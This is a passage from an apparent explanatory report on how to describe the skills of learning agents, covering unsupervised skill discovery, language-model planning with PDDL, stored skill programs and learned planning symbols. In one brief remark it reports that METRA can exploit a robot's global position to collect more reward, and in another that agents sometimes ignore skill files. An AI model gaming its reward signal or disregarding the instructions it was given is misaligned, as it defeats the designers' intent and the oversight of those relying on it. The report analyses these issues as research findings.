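A classifier can easily tell two skills apart even when they are nearly the same. If the ant leans slightly left under one label and slightly right under another, a good classifier will separate them, and the agent can collect almost the full 1.39 nats per step while standing still. The bonus for randomness discourages this, but once the classifier reliably identifies each skill, the agent gains nothing by making the skills more different.

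Later methods reward distance instead, and the one that other researchers most often build on is METRA, from 2024. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, set out its objective before proposing changes to it. A network φ assigns each state a point in a small space, and z is a direction in that space. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

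```
r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z      with  ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1  for neighbouring states
```

If z is (1, 0) and a step moves the point by (0.6, 0.8), the agent earns 0.6. Over a whole run, the rewards add up to (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z because the intermediate terms cancel, so standing still in a recognisable pose earns nothing. The limit on each step prevents the network from raising the reward by stretching its map, so to earn 100 the agent must reach a state at least 100 steps from where it began. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) derives the same reward from the Wasserstein dependency measure, which, unlike mutual information, accounts for how far apart states are.

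*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) points out that this objective favours skills that move through the state space as fast as possible, which an engineer may not want. According to *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), METRA can exploit the robot's global position if the state description includes it. Because position is unbounded while joint angles are limited, the robot gets more reward for travelling than for any change of posture.

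The best recent results don't form a single ranking. *AMPED* (2025) describes a method that balances exploration against diversity, and reports that it beat METRA on every task tested. On a task where a four-legged robot has to stand, AMPED scored 906 and two versions of METRA scored 333 and 240, over ten training runs each. However, the benchmark had no METRA implementation, so the AMPED team wrote its own. The comparison also left out tasks with camera images, where METRA has published successes.

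Park and colleagues report that their method, GenDa, reached more states or completed more tasks than four other methods in every environment they tried, and that it learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and fish where the others failed. They used four training runs per method and did not compare GenDa with AMPED. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Discovering Temporal Structure* and conclude that it is still unclear what makes a good set of reusable behaviours.

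Some researchers have responded by adding a little human guidance. *COLLIE* (2026) reviews methods that use prior knowledge to mark preferred regions of the state space or to bring skills closer to human values. DIAYN already included a simple version of this. In the ant experiment, the classifier received only the ant's centre of mass, so skills had to differ in where they took the ant. The controller then did better on the waypoint task.

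### How much a set of skills covers

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask whether skills that maximise mutual information prepare an agent for every task. They represent a policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each state. In a world with three states, a policy that spends half its time in the first and a quarter in each of the others is the point (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

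If the reward depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some such reward. An agent with a skill at every corner could therefore earn the highest possible reward on any such task by picking the right skill.

Maximising mutual information puts every skill at a corner, so each one is the best possible policy for some task, but most corners have no skill. At the maximum, all the skills must be equally far from their average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. In a world with |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common distance is one more. Each skill adds an equation that these |S| numbers must satisfy, so |S| skills determine them completely. There can be at most |S| distinct skills, while there can be as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number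 of actions.

The locked room has 22 states and five actions, so the method can learn at most 22 skills there, while the upper limit on the number of corners is 5²², or about 2.4 quadrillion. The actual number of corners is far smaller, because many policies differ only in states they never reach. Even so, Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that such methods will generally miss some optimal policies however many labels the engineer provides. Extra labels produce duplicate skills. In one of their three-state examples, the method finds only two skills.

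They also prove a more favourable result, that the average of the skills' state distributions is the best starting point for an agent that must adapt to the worst reward an adversary could choose. The agent's loss is the reward it misses after adapting plus the divergence between its old and new state distributions.

Both results assume a finite set of states, rewards that depend only on the state, and no approximation error from neural networks. The limit of |S| skills also assumes that the corners are not equidistant by coincidence. The adaptation result assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly, but a real learner would first have to explore how its actions affect the states it visits. The researchers call this model idealised. Their proofs concern mutual information, so they don't show what distance-based methods cover.

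The limit also applies to single skills, and an agent that switches between skills can do things that none of them does alone. In the DIAYN experiments, none of the ant's skills walked in a straight line, yet the controller got the ant through its waypoints by switching between them. An assessor who had tested the skills one by one could easily have underestimated what the ant could do.

### Why learned skills are hard to describe

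The number in "skill 3" has meaning only within the networks that used it during training. Someone has to run the skill to find out what it does, and its behaviour may change as training continues. Park and colleagues show that the same skill label z produces different paths at different stages of METRA's training. This also interferes with learning, because the agent keeps training on stored runs whose labels no longer fit. GenDa therefore relabels each stored run using the current map φ.

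Another approach looks for skills in recordings of behaviour. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) presents a program that cuts recorded runs of *Minecraft* and a similar game, *Craftax*, into repeated segments and groups these into larger ones. The program uses only what is visible on the screen, not the agent's actions or rewards, so in principle an outsider could apply it to a black-box agent. The paper calls the resulting skills semantically interpretable, but a segment labelled "collect wood" shows only that the agent collected wood in those recordings.

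Another difficulty is describing when a behaviour stops. In option-critic, a network computes the stopping probability, and its weights don't translate into a condition such as "the door is open". DIAYN's skills have no stopping rule. In training, each skill label stays fixed for the whole run, and the controller later switched skills every 100 steps for the ant and every ten for the cheetah. Wayfarer's options stop with the same probability at every step. If that probability were 0.1, an option would last ten steps on average, but 27% of uses would end within three. An option that always heads for the door would often stop before the agent got there, so any statement of its effect would need to include a probability.

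Even a skill with a clear result may not matter to a user. DIAYN's reward does not distinguish running from falling over if the classifier can recognise both. The classifier may also separate skills that the assessor's vocabulary cannot, such as two that leave a robot in the same place with its legs at different angles.

A skill may also work only in the states on which it was trained. Park and colleagues trained a METRA agent that always started at position (0, 0), then started it from other positions with the same labels. The paths changed because the policy had come to rely on absolute position, which shouldn't matter to a skill such as walking forward. GenDa counters this by filtering such information out of the policy's input. Lintunen and Machado, by contrast, report that options discovered in one part of a game worked in parts that the agent had not yet seen. An assessor can't tell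 in advance whether a skill will work in new states. An accurate description of the METRA agent's skills would need the precondition "the agent starts near (0, 0)", and a user's vocabulary might well have no predicate for that.

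## How do language-model agents plan, write and store behaviours?

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends the model a description of the current situation and carries out the actions the model writes in reply. The model writes its behaviours as text that an assessor may be able to read, whereas a reinforcement learner's numbered skills have no meaning outside its networks.

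The model can write a plan action by action. It can instead describe the problem in PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner, or write a program that calls primitive actions. The agent can store the program if it works. The locked room from earlier can illustrate all three methods. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out, which takes at least twelve actions.

### Writing the plan directly

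Suppose the model receives a correct PDDL description of the room and returns a plan that begins "right, up, up, left, use". A separate program, the validator, then goes through the plan from the starting state. It checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects and finally checks whether the goal has been met. If the model omits the first "use", the agent never picks up the key, and the validator rejects the plan at the tenth action, where the agent tries to unlock the door.

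In 2023 and 2024, researchers repeatedly found that language models could not plan reliably. Subbarao Kambhampati's group did much of this work, including the 2024 paper "LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks". A particularly hard test replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. This does not affect a classical planner, but the models of the time failed almost completely.

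In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp report that this finding no longer holds for newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. The largest tasks involve hundreds of objects and need more than a thousand actions. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The planners had 30 minutes per task, and a validator checked the models' plans.

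| | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, obscured names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of eleven tasks over the best planner is less certain, because each model tried each task only once. In a package-delivery domain, Gemini solved four more tasks with obscured names than with ordinary ones, which suggests how much the totals can vary by chance.

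The totals also don't show the large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Because of these differences, "the agent can plan" would be too general to be a good capability description of either system.

A model can sometimes recognise a familiar puzzle even when the names are obscured. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules alone. It identified four of the eight domains this way, so its training may have helped with those. In the other four, it still solved 134 tasks with obscured names, compared with 141 with ordinary names, so familiarity can't explain most of its success.

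Its reasoning also shows that in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This can waste moves, but it needs very little search, which may help to explain how models write valid plans of more than 200 actions. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They also use far less computing power, typically solving a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

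Other tests have given much lower scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, report that GPT-5.2 solved 6.2% of 600 Blocksworld tasks with obscured names, while GLM-5 solved 82%. Those tasks come from an older collection and have at most five blocks. The older GPT-5 had solved 12 (27%) of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 obscured Blocksworld tasks, which had up to 477 blocks. Differences in prompts and settings seem more likely to explain GPT-5.2's lower score than a decline in ability between the two versions. An assessor who quotes a success rate for direct planning should therefore also report how the test was set up.

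### Writing a model for a planner

Often nobody has written a PDDL file, and the user can only describe the problem in English. For the locked room, the language model would choose predicates such as "has key", write preconditions and effects for the five actions, and state where everything starts. A classical planner would then find the twelve steps. The language model has to get the rules right, but no longer has to track the agent's position from one action to the next.

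Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, tested an agent that writes PDDL files from an English description. The description gives the names of the actions and objects, the starting state and the goal, but no preconditions or effects. The agent can revise the files with the help of a syntax checker and a planner. It can also call a reviewer, a second use of a language model, to check the plan for mistakes against the English description. Finally, a simulator with its own rules runs the plan.

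With DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model, the agent solved 95 of 106 problems from four domains. It failed to produce a plan for two, and its plans for the other nine did not work in the simulator. When the same model wrote plans directly, it solved 79 problems, none with more than 100 objects, while the agent with PDDL solved the problem with the most objects.

The method's success depends heavily on which model writes the files. Gemma 4 31b solved 65 of the problems, and Llama 4 Scout solved none because it almost never wrote valid PDDL. Laule and colleagues ran each problem only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

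### A valid plan for the wrong world

A few of the nine failures may have come from a step that translates plans into the simulator's format. The rest were valid plans for a faulty description of the world. Let s₀, T and G be the true starting state, transition function and goal, and let ŝ₀, T̂ and Ĝ be the versions in the model's files. For a plan a₁, …, aₙ, the planner guarantees that

```
T̂( … T̂( T̂(ŝ₀, a₁), a₂ ) … , aₙ ) ∈ Ĝ
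```

The user needs the same statement to hold without the hats. A validator that uses the model's own files can't establish this, because it never compares them with the real environment. In the locked room, three mistakes would have quite different results:

| Mistake in the PDDL file | What the planner finds | What happens in the room |
|---|---|---|
| No link between the starting cell and the next one | No plan | The agent stays where it is |
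| No requirement that the door be unlocked | Right, four times | The agent walks into the locked door |
| A false rule that the agent needs the key to pass even an unlocked door | The usual twelve steps | The agent gets out |

The first mistake shows up as soon as the planner runs. Jiang and colleagues give a similar example from a delivery problem, in which the truck cannot move because the file leaves out a connection between two places. They supplied the rules and had the models write only the objects, starting state and goal. Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote files in the correct format 76.3% of the time, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those files.

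A missing precondition is harder to notice because it makes the problem easier. In one of Laule and colleagues' domains, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The arm can't lift a ring from underneath another, but the description only implies this. Language models often omitted the rule, and the planner then pulled rings from the bottom of a stack.

With DeepSeek, the agent solved 28 of the 30 ring problems with the reviewer and 12 without it. Yet DeepSeek solved 29 when it wrote the plans directly, so it could apparently follow the rule in a plan even though it often failed to write the rule down. The reviewer is also a language model, so it cannot replace a test in the real environment. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agent solved 15 of 20 problems with the reviewer and 17 without it.

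Even a successful run would not reveal the third mistake in the table. It would matter only if somebody left the door unlocked and removed the key. The planner would then wrongly report that the agent could not get out.

### Writing and keeping programs

A language model can also write a program for the task. With suitable functions to call, a program for the locked room might be:

```
def leave_room():
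    """Leaves the room through the door."""
    if not has_key():
        walk_to(find("key"))
        use()
    walk_to(cell_beside("door"))
    use()
    walk_to(find("door"))
```

Unlike a macro-action, which is a fixed sequence of moves, this program also works from other starting cells and with the key in other places, as long as `find` and `walk_to` can handle them. An agent that stores the program has acquired a skill without changing the language model.

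Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, built up a library of such programs while playing *Minecraft*. The language model GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's situation and possessions, such as making a stone sword. It then wrote a program for the task, and the agent ran it in the game. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the agent had completed the task. If not, GPT-4 revised the program using the results and any error messages. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

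Voyager stored each successful program with a short description written by a language model. It also converted the description into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, it used these numbers to retrieve the five most relevant programs and included them in the prompt. New programs could call old ones, so the agent could build long behaviours out of shorter ones, much as a planner does with macros.

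### What happens without ready-made functions

`leave_room` is short because somebody else wrote `find` and `walk_to`. With only the five primitive actions, the language model would also have to write code to search for a route. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such ready-made functions matter in robot control. Twelve models wrote Python programs for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another. Each model had 100 trials per task in each condition.

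In the easiest condition, the program could call a function that returned a way to grasp "the red cube", and the simulator supplied exact positions. The next condition kept these functions but made them rely on camera images. Fu and colleagues then split these functions into smaller ones. One found the pixels that matched a phrase, another proposed grasps relative to the camera, and another calculated the joint angles for a given hand position. The language model had to connect them and do the geometry in between. The hardest condition also removed the examples of how to call each function.

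Average success fell at every stage, only partly because more programs crashed. Seven of the researchers wrote their own programs with the same basic functions, and these succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. No model matched that rate in a single attempt, but the researchers had the advantage of being able to test and debug their programs beforehand.

Even the basic functions perform much of the task. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) describes them as predefined tools for perception and control, and contrasts such tests with its own, in which agents control a robot more directly. A model that does well in CaP-X has done so with a particular image recogniser and motion solver, and might do much worse with others.

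Models recovered some of the lost performance when they could see the results and try again. Printed output and error messages helped most models. Adding raw camera images gave worse results than text alone, but results improved when a second model described in words what had changed in the image. With this kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better with the basic functions than it had in a single attempt with the ready-made ones.

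Fu and colleagues combined these written descriptions with two further additions in a system called CaP-Agent0. At each turn it generates nine candidate programs and merges them into one. It can also call functions from a library of reusable code. A version that used three language models had these results with the basic functions:

| Task | Success over 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
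| Stack one cube on another | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Take a stack apart and rebuild it | 89% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 74% |
| Pass an object between arms | 20% |
| Insert a peg | 0% |

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, but its average of 68.3% was about 20 points lower than theirs. The library's functions came from successful programs for these same tasks, so the scores don't show how useful the library would be on other tasks.

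On 30 other tabletop tasks, which put objects in unfamiliar places or altered the instructions, CaP-Agent0's average success rate ranged from 12% to 26% across six groups of tests. π0.5, a model trained to control robots directly, did better in two of the three groups with moved objects but almost always failed when the instructions changed. CaP-Agent0 had higher success rates on two tasks with a mobile robot. It picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for a human-written program, and matched that program's 72% at picking up a soda can.

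### What a skill's name and description are worth

An assessor can test a description such as "leaves the room through the door", but not a label like "skill 3". However, the agent wrote the description itself, and in a system like Voyager such descriptions are there to help the agent find relevant code. They don't need to list every condition and side effect for that. This description of `leave_room` doesn't mention that the behaviour needs a key the agent can reach, even when the door is already unlocked, or that the agent keeps the key after leaving.

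Some entries in a skill library don't describe results. CaP-Agent0's library has nine functions, which Gemini 3 Pro selected from successful programs because they recurred and weren't specific to one task. Eight do calculations, such as converting pixels to positions in space, and the ninth, `select_top_down_grasp`, chooses among possible grasps. None of them moves the robot, so although they help a language model write programs, an assessor can't learn from them what results the robot can achieve.

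The function `select_top_down_grasp` is described as selecting a vertical grasp, but by default it accepts any grasp within about 37 degrees of vertical. In one program that Fu and colleagues published, the agent raises the limit to 60 degrees if no grasp meets the stricter test. The function also assumes that the gripper approaches objects along a particular axis, which is true of the robot in the experiments, but this assumption is stated only in a comment inside the code. An assessor who saw only the name and description would not know that the function might choose badly on a different robot.

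Another published program shows how much a name can leave out. The instruction was to put a blue cube on a yellow one, and the cubes were stacked with blue at the bottom, yellow in the middle and green on top. The program successfully moved the green cube 20 centimetres to one side and the yellow cube 20 centimetres to the other, then put the blue cube on the yellow one. Fu and colleagues didn't add this program to the library, but suppose an agent stored it under the name "place the blue cube on the yellow cube".

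The name would not show that the program moves the green cube, or that it never checks whether the new spot is free. It would also not show that the program stops before touching anything if it can't find a green cube, even though the task would be easier without one. The function for picking up cubes reports success as soon as the arm has finished moving, without checking that the gripper is holding anything. An assessor who can rerun the program could uncover these problems by removing the green cube or making the robot miss its grasp.

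Agents can also load skills published by others, usually as folders of written instructions with optional scripts. The AllSpark Team (2026), in *Skill2Env*, downloaded more than 47,000 such folders and kept just over 3,000 that served a clear purpose, could run on its Linux system and needed only data and services that it could provide. The other descriptions may have been accurate, but a capability description should also list the hardware, permissions and outside services a skill needs, because these are preconditions just as keys and doors are. Written instructions also work only if the language model follows them, and agents sometimes ignore skill files.

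An accurate description of a stored program can go out of date even if the program's code stays the same, because the program calls other software that can change. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the image recogniser often picked out a can of tomato sauce when a program searched for alphabet soup. An update to the recogniser could fix this error or introduce new ones, and either would change the behaviour of every skill that uses it.

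Changing the language model can matter just as much. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, on three of the robot tasks. With the same functions and documentation, its success rate at stacking cubes in simulation rose from 4% to 44%. In one program the model wrote before this training, the arm moves to the green cube and opens its gripper without picking up the red one. A capability description for such an agent should therefore state which versions of the language model, the stored code and the surrounding tools the assessor tested.

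## If an agent's skills are known, what symbols are needed to describe them?

A stored program usually has a name and a description in English, while a reinforcement learner's option has neither. Either way, somebody has to choose which facts about the world to include in a description of the skill. In the locked room, "has the key" seems relevant and "is in the second column" doesn't, but that choice rests on human intuition about a very simple problem. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) showed how to derive the choice from the skills themselves.

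A symbol here is the name of a set of states, together with a test for whether a given state belongs to the set. For example, "beside the door" names all the states in which the agent stands next to the door. The agent already has a collection of options, each with a start set of states in which it can run and an end set of states in which it might stop. The question is which sets the agent must be able to name to work out whether a sequence of options will run to the end.

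### Testing whether a sequence can run

Suppose the agent is somewhere in a set of states Z. It can be sure of starting a first skill only if every state in Z is in that skill's start set. Running the skill leaves the agent somewhere in a new set, the image of Z, and it can be sure of starting a second skill only if the whole image lies inside the second start set. For skills o₁, …, oₙ with start sets I₁, …, Iₙ, the test is

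```
Z₀ = Z
Zⱼ = Im(Zⱼ₋₁, oⱼ)                for j = 1, …, n
feasible  ⇔  Zⱼ₋₁ ⊆ Iⱼ           for every j = 1, …, n
```

where Im(X, o) is the set of states in which skill o might end if it starts in X. A goal fits into the same test as one more skill, which does nothing and can start only in goal states.

The locked room has 22 states, and three skills might look like this:

| Skill | Start set | End set | What it changes |
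|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | The 7 states without the key | On the key's cell, with the key, door locked | Position, key |
| Go to door | All 22 states | The 3 states beside the door | Position |
| Open door | Beside the locked door with the key | Beside the unlocked door with the key | Lock |

Let Z be the seven states without the key. The sequence "fetch key, go to door, open door" passes. All seven states are in the start set of "fetch key", which always leads to the same state. From there the agent can go to the door, and it arrives beside the locked door with the key, where "open door" can start. The sequence "go to door, open door" fails because the agent arrives without the key.

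It would be simpler to compare each skill's whole end set with the next start set. That works for skills that always finish in much the same states wherever they begin. It doesn't work for "go to door", whose end set includes standing beside the door without the key, so the simpler test would reject both sequences. Konidaris and colleagues therefore record which variables each skill changes and carry the others over:

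```
Im(X, o) = End(o) ∩ Remainder(X, o)
```

Remainder(X, o) is X without any restrictions on the variables that o changes. After "fetch key", X is "on the key's cell, has the key, door locked". Going to the door changes only the position, so the remainder is "has the key, door locked". Combining this with "beside the door" gives the one state that the next skill needs.

### In what sense the symbols are necessary

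Names for the start sets and a way to compute images are enough to decide whether any sequence of skills is feasible, because the test uses nothing else. They are also necessary. If even one state in an image falls outside the next start set, the sequence can fail, so any correct test must distinguish states inside that set from states outside it. For example, a vocabulary without "has the key" can't distinguish an agent that can open the locked door from one that can't.

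Three yes-or-no facts are enough to describe the three skills above: whether the agent has the key, whether it is beside the door, and whether the door is locked. A larger room would need no more. Konidaris and colleagues make this point with a robot that has separate skills for approaching a key, picking it up, approaching a lock and opening it. Four facts are enough on a small grid, on a large grid, and for a real robot with cameras and motors, because the skills handle the extra detail.

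Which symbols are necessary depends on the agent's skills. If a robot's skills take it to the middle of each wall of a room, it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If it instead follows the walls and stops at corners and doors, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". Adding a skill can therefore make the old symbols inadequate even if the room hasn't changed. The full set of symbols is necessary only for getting an answer for every possible sequence of skills from every starting set, so an assessor who cares about only a few of these may need fewer symbols.

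The result also doesn't guarantee a short list of symbols. A skill could send each starting state to a different, unrelated end state, in which case its image has no compact description. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to a different room depending on the door, so the agent has to treat it as one skill per door. In the worst case, the number of symbols grows exponentially with the number of variables that skills change together.

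Konidaris and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated playroom with 20 skills, in which 33 numbers describe each state. They wrote the start and end sets by hand, and a program turned these into 20 symbols and a PDDL file. A standard planner then found a plan of 13 skills in under three milliseconds.

Sets that the agent learned from experience were much less useful. The skill that moves the hand to the green button leaves it within 0.05 units of the button, which is also the limit for pressing it. A learning program trained on thousands of examples estimated that limit as about 0.046 in one direction. The test would therefore reject a working sequence that left the hand at 0.048. Because the test accepts only plans that are certain to work, a tiny error in one variable can rule out a plan.

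### Replacing sets with probabilities

The probabilistic version replaces the set Z with a distribution, which gives the probability of being in each state. It replaces each start set with a classifier, a function that gives the probability that the skill can run in a state. The probability of being able to start skill j, given that the earlier ones ran, is then

```
pⱼ = Σ Zⱼ₋₁(s) · P(s ∈ Iⱼ)
```

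with the sum taken over all states s. (For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.) The probability of completing the sequence is the product of these numbers.

Suppose "fetch key" leaves the agent holding the key in 90% of runs. The other two skills behave as before, but the agent has had to learn where "open door" can start. Beside the locked door, its classifier gives a probability of 0.95 that the skill can start if the agent has the key, and 0.10 if it doesn't. The first two skills can certainly start, and the estimated probability that the third can start is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. The true probability is 0.9, and the difference of 0.035 comes from the classifier's errors.

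The agent learns the classifiers and the end-state distributions from trial runs. At each state, it records which skills could start, and these records train the classifiers. It also records where each skill ended. A density estimate turns those end states into a distribution by placing a small hump of probability on each one and adding the humps together.

Konidaris and colleagues tested this on a computer game in which a character has to find a key, unlock a door, collect treasure and return to the start. The agent ran its nine skills 4,000 times in random order. A clustering program split the skills into 39 cases with different conditions or results, and the agent derived 30 symbols and 345 rules in a probabilistic extension of PDDL. An off-the-shelf planner then solved the whole game in under a fifth of a second, though even the shortest solution takes 42 skill executions, or about 3,800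 primitive actions. The learned probabilities could also be accurate. For example, the agent estimated that a handle flips with probability 0.795, and the game's code sets it at 0.8.

The researchers also used a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. A bright light in the cupboard blinded the robot's camera, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. After 167 skill runs, which they chose by hand, the robot had rules that captured both facts. When asked to move the bottle to the cupboard, it turned off the light, opened the cupboard and only then went back to the cooler for the bottle.

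The robot's rules show why an assessor should be careful with such probabilities. One rule gives opening the cooler about an 8% chance of failure, because the lid bounced shut in one of 13 attempts. Another gives turning on the switch a 14% chance of failure, which the researchers attribute to learning errors. Both numbers appear in the file in the same form, so an assessor needs the records of the trial runs to tell which one reflects the robot's actual behaviour.

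### Inventing predicates

*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied the same procedure to skills that a simulated agent had taught itself. But the resulting symbols are specific to one environment, which *Learning Portable Representations* calls a major shortcoming. Konidaris and colleagues had already pointed out that an office robot would have to learn separately what happens when it picks up each object in each location. Predicates avoid this because a single predicate, such as "holding", can apply to any block.

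In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) developed a way to invent predicates from demonstrations. Like ABSTRIPS, their planner first makes an abstract plan, such as "pick up block 1, put it on block 2", then searches for exact grasps and positions that carry it out. People supply a few predicates for stating goals, such as "on", and the program looks for others that make planning faster.

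Running the full planner for every possible set of predicates would take far too long, so the program runs only the abstract search and estimates whether each abstract plan would work:

```
P(plan works) = (1 − ε) · ε^|c − c*|        with ε = 0.00001
```

Here c is the number of steps in the abstract plan and c* is the number in the demonstration. The demonstrations are close to the shortest possible, so a plan with fewer steps probably omits something. A difference of one step reduces the estimate to about one in 100,000.

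The program generates 200 candidate predicates from simple building blocks, such as a threshold on one measurement, "not" and "for all". It then adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces estimated planning time. In a block-stacking task, the planner at first tried to stack blocks without picking them up. The first invented predicate, which amounted to "holding", fixed this. The second, "nothing above", made the planner clear a block before lifting it, and the third, "hand empty", stopped it from planning to hold two blocks at once.

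The researchers tested the planner on new tasks with more objects than in training and allowed ten seconds for each. These are the percentages solved, averaged over ten repetitions with 50 tasks each:

| Task | Goal predicates only | Invented predicates | Hand-made predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 39.6 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Stacking blocks | 3.2 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Painting objects | 0 | 100 | 99.6 |
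| Assembling with tools | 0 | 96.8 | 100 |

The invented predicates are about as good as the hand-made ones, but people's choices influenced them indirectly because the demonstrations came from a planner that used the hand-made predicates. The program also had an exact simulator of each environment.

Predicates that speed up planning don't necessarily describe what the robot can do. In the first task in the table, the program invented the predicate "this block is not on any target" and made it a precondition for picking up a block. The robot could pick up a block from a target, but it would rarely have a reason to. An assessor who read the rule as a capability description would wrongly conclude that the robot can't. The method's requirement for each rule is also much weaker than the feasibility test's, since a rule only has to hold from one matching state, not all of them.

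In *From Reals to Logic and Back*, Shah, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) start without given skills and derive both predicates and high-level actions from recordings of robot movements. They look for high-scoring regions among the possible relative positions of two objects, where a region's score is the share of successful runs that enter it divided by the share of positions it covers. If 80% of the runs bring the gripper into a region that covers 1% of the positions, the region scores 0.8/0.01 = 80. A region that covers half the positions and appears in every run scores only 2. The small region might correspond to the predicate "holding", and entering or leaving it becomes an action. The researchers report that some of the invented predicates resemble familiar ones such as "on", while others are specific to the robot and task.

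A program can also get its candidate predicates from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad collections of text or images. Given pictures of a kitchen, a vision-language model might suggest "the drawer is open". People can read such suggestions, but the program can choose only from them. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) argues that this dependence limits such methods in more complicated environments. It presents neural networks that learn predicates without a list of candidates, though the learned predicates have no names.

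### Symbols that fit the agent and words that people understand

The robot with the bottle shows that machine-made symbols can fit a task well and still badly mislead a reader. The robot never learned a symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard" and didn't need one, because a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper had to be in the cupboard. Its rule for picking up the bottle from the cupboard therefore requires that the bottle not be in the cooler. If somebody took the bottle out of the room, the rule would wrongly predict that the robot could pick it up from the empty cupboard.

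The system in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) uses a neural network to compress each image into a string of bits, and a planner treats each bit as a true-or-false statement. An individual bit may not match any human idea. *Learning Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Planning Models via Cube-Space Priors* (2020) contrasts symbols generated from images in this way with "parasitic" symbols, which a program takes from human text.

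Human words have the opposite problem. Let f be the abstraction function from detailed states to a person's descriptions, and let I be a skill's start set. The person can state the precondition exactly only if, for every description s̃,

```
f⁻¹(s̃) ⊆ I     or     f⁻¹(s̃) ∩ I = ∅
```

The skill must be able to start in all the states that fit the description or in none of them. If the vocabulary for the locked room has no word for the key, "beside the locked door" covers one state in which "open door" can start and one in which it can't. The assessor could leave the skill out of the description, which understates what the agent can do, or include it, which makes the description false. Giving a probability doesn't fully solve the problem, because the probability depends on the mix of trials. If the agent holds the key in 60% of the trials, the assessor will record 60% success, but a different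 mix could give 10%.

An engineer can also start with the symbols and have the robot learn skills that fit them. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), people give a robot its predicates, and the robot learns skills whose preconditions and effects those predicates can express. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) presents a related method that learns the symbols from demonstrations, then uses them to learn skills. When people supply the predicates, the skill descriptions are readable from the start, but the robot may never learn a useful behaviour that the predicates don't cover. Shah and colleagues give the example of a truck parking with a trailer, for which planning researchers have no useful high-level actions.

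### Teaching a program what a word means

Verma and colleagues assume that the assessor already has a test for every predicate. If no test exists, they point to research on learning users' concepts, including papers by Kim and colleagues (2018) and Sreedharan and colleagues (2022). They also point to tutoring software that teaches users a fixed vocabulary instead.

One way to learn a concept is to train a classifier. The user marks some states as fitting the concept and others as not, and the program learns to label new states. It may learn the wrong distinction. If the agent holds the key in every example of "beside the door" and in none of the counterexamples, a classifier that has learned "has the key" instead will label them all correctly.

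A learned classifier may also go wrong in states unlike any in its training. This happened in the treasure game, although the classifiers there learned start sets rather than a user's words. The agent had seen only one open place near the top of the screen, where it could climb down a ladder. The classifier learned that being high up was enough, so the agent derived rules for climbing down from inside solid walls. The mistake was harmless because the character could never get inside a wall, but an assessor who deliberately sets up unusual states would run into such mistakes more often.

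Small classifier errors also add up. If each classifier is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four predicates in a description will be right in only about 81% of states. When a test contradicts the description, the assessor can't tell whether the agent failed or a classifier mislabelled the state. Having a person label some of the states the agent reached during the tests would help to tell these cases apart.

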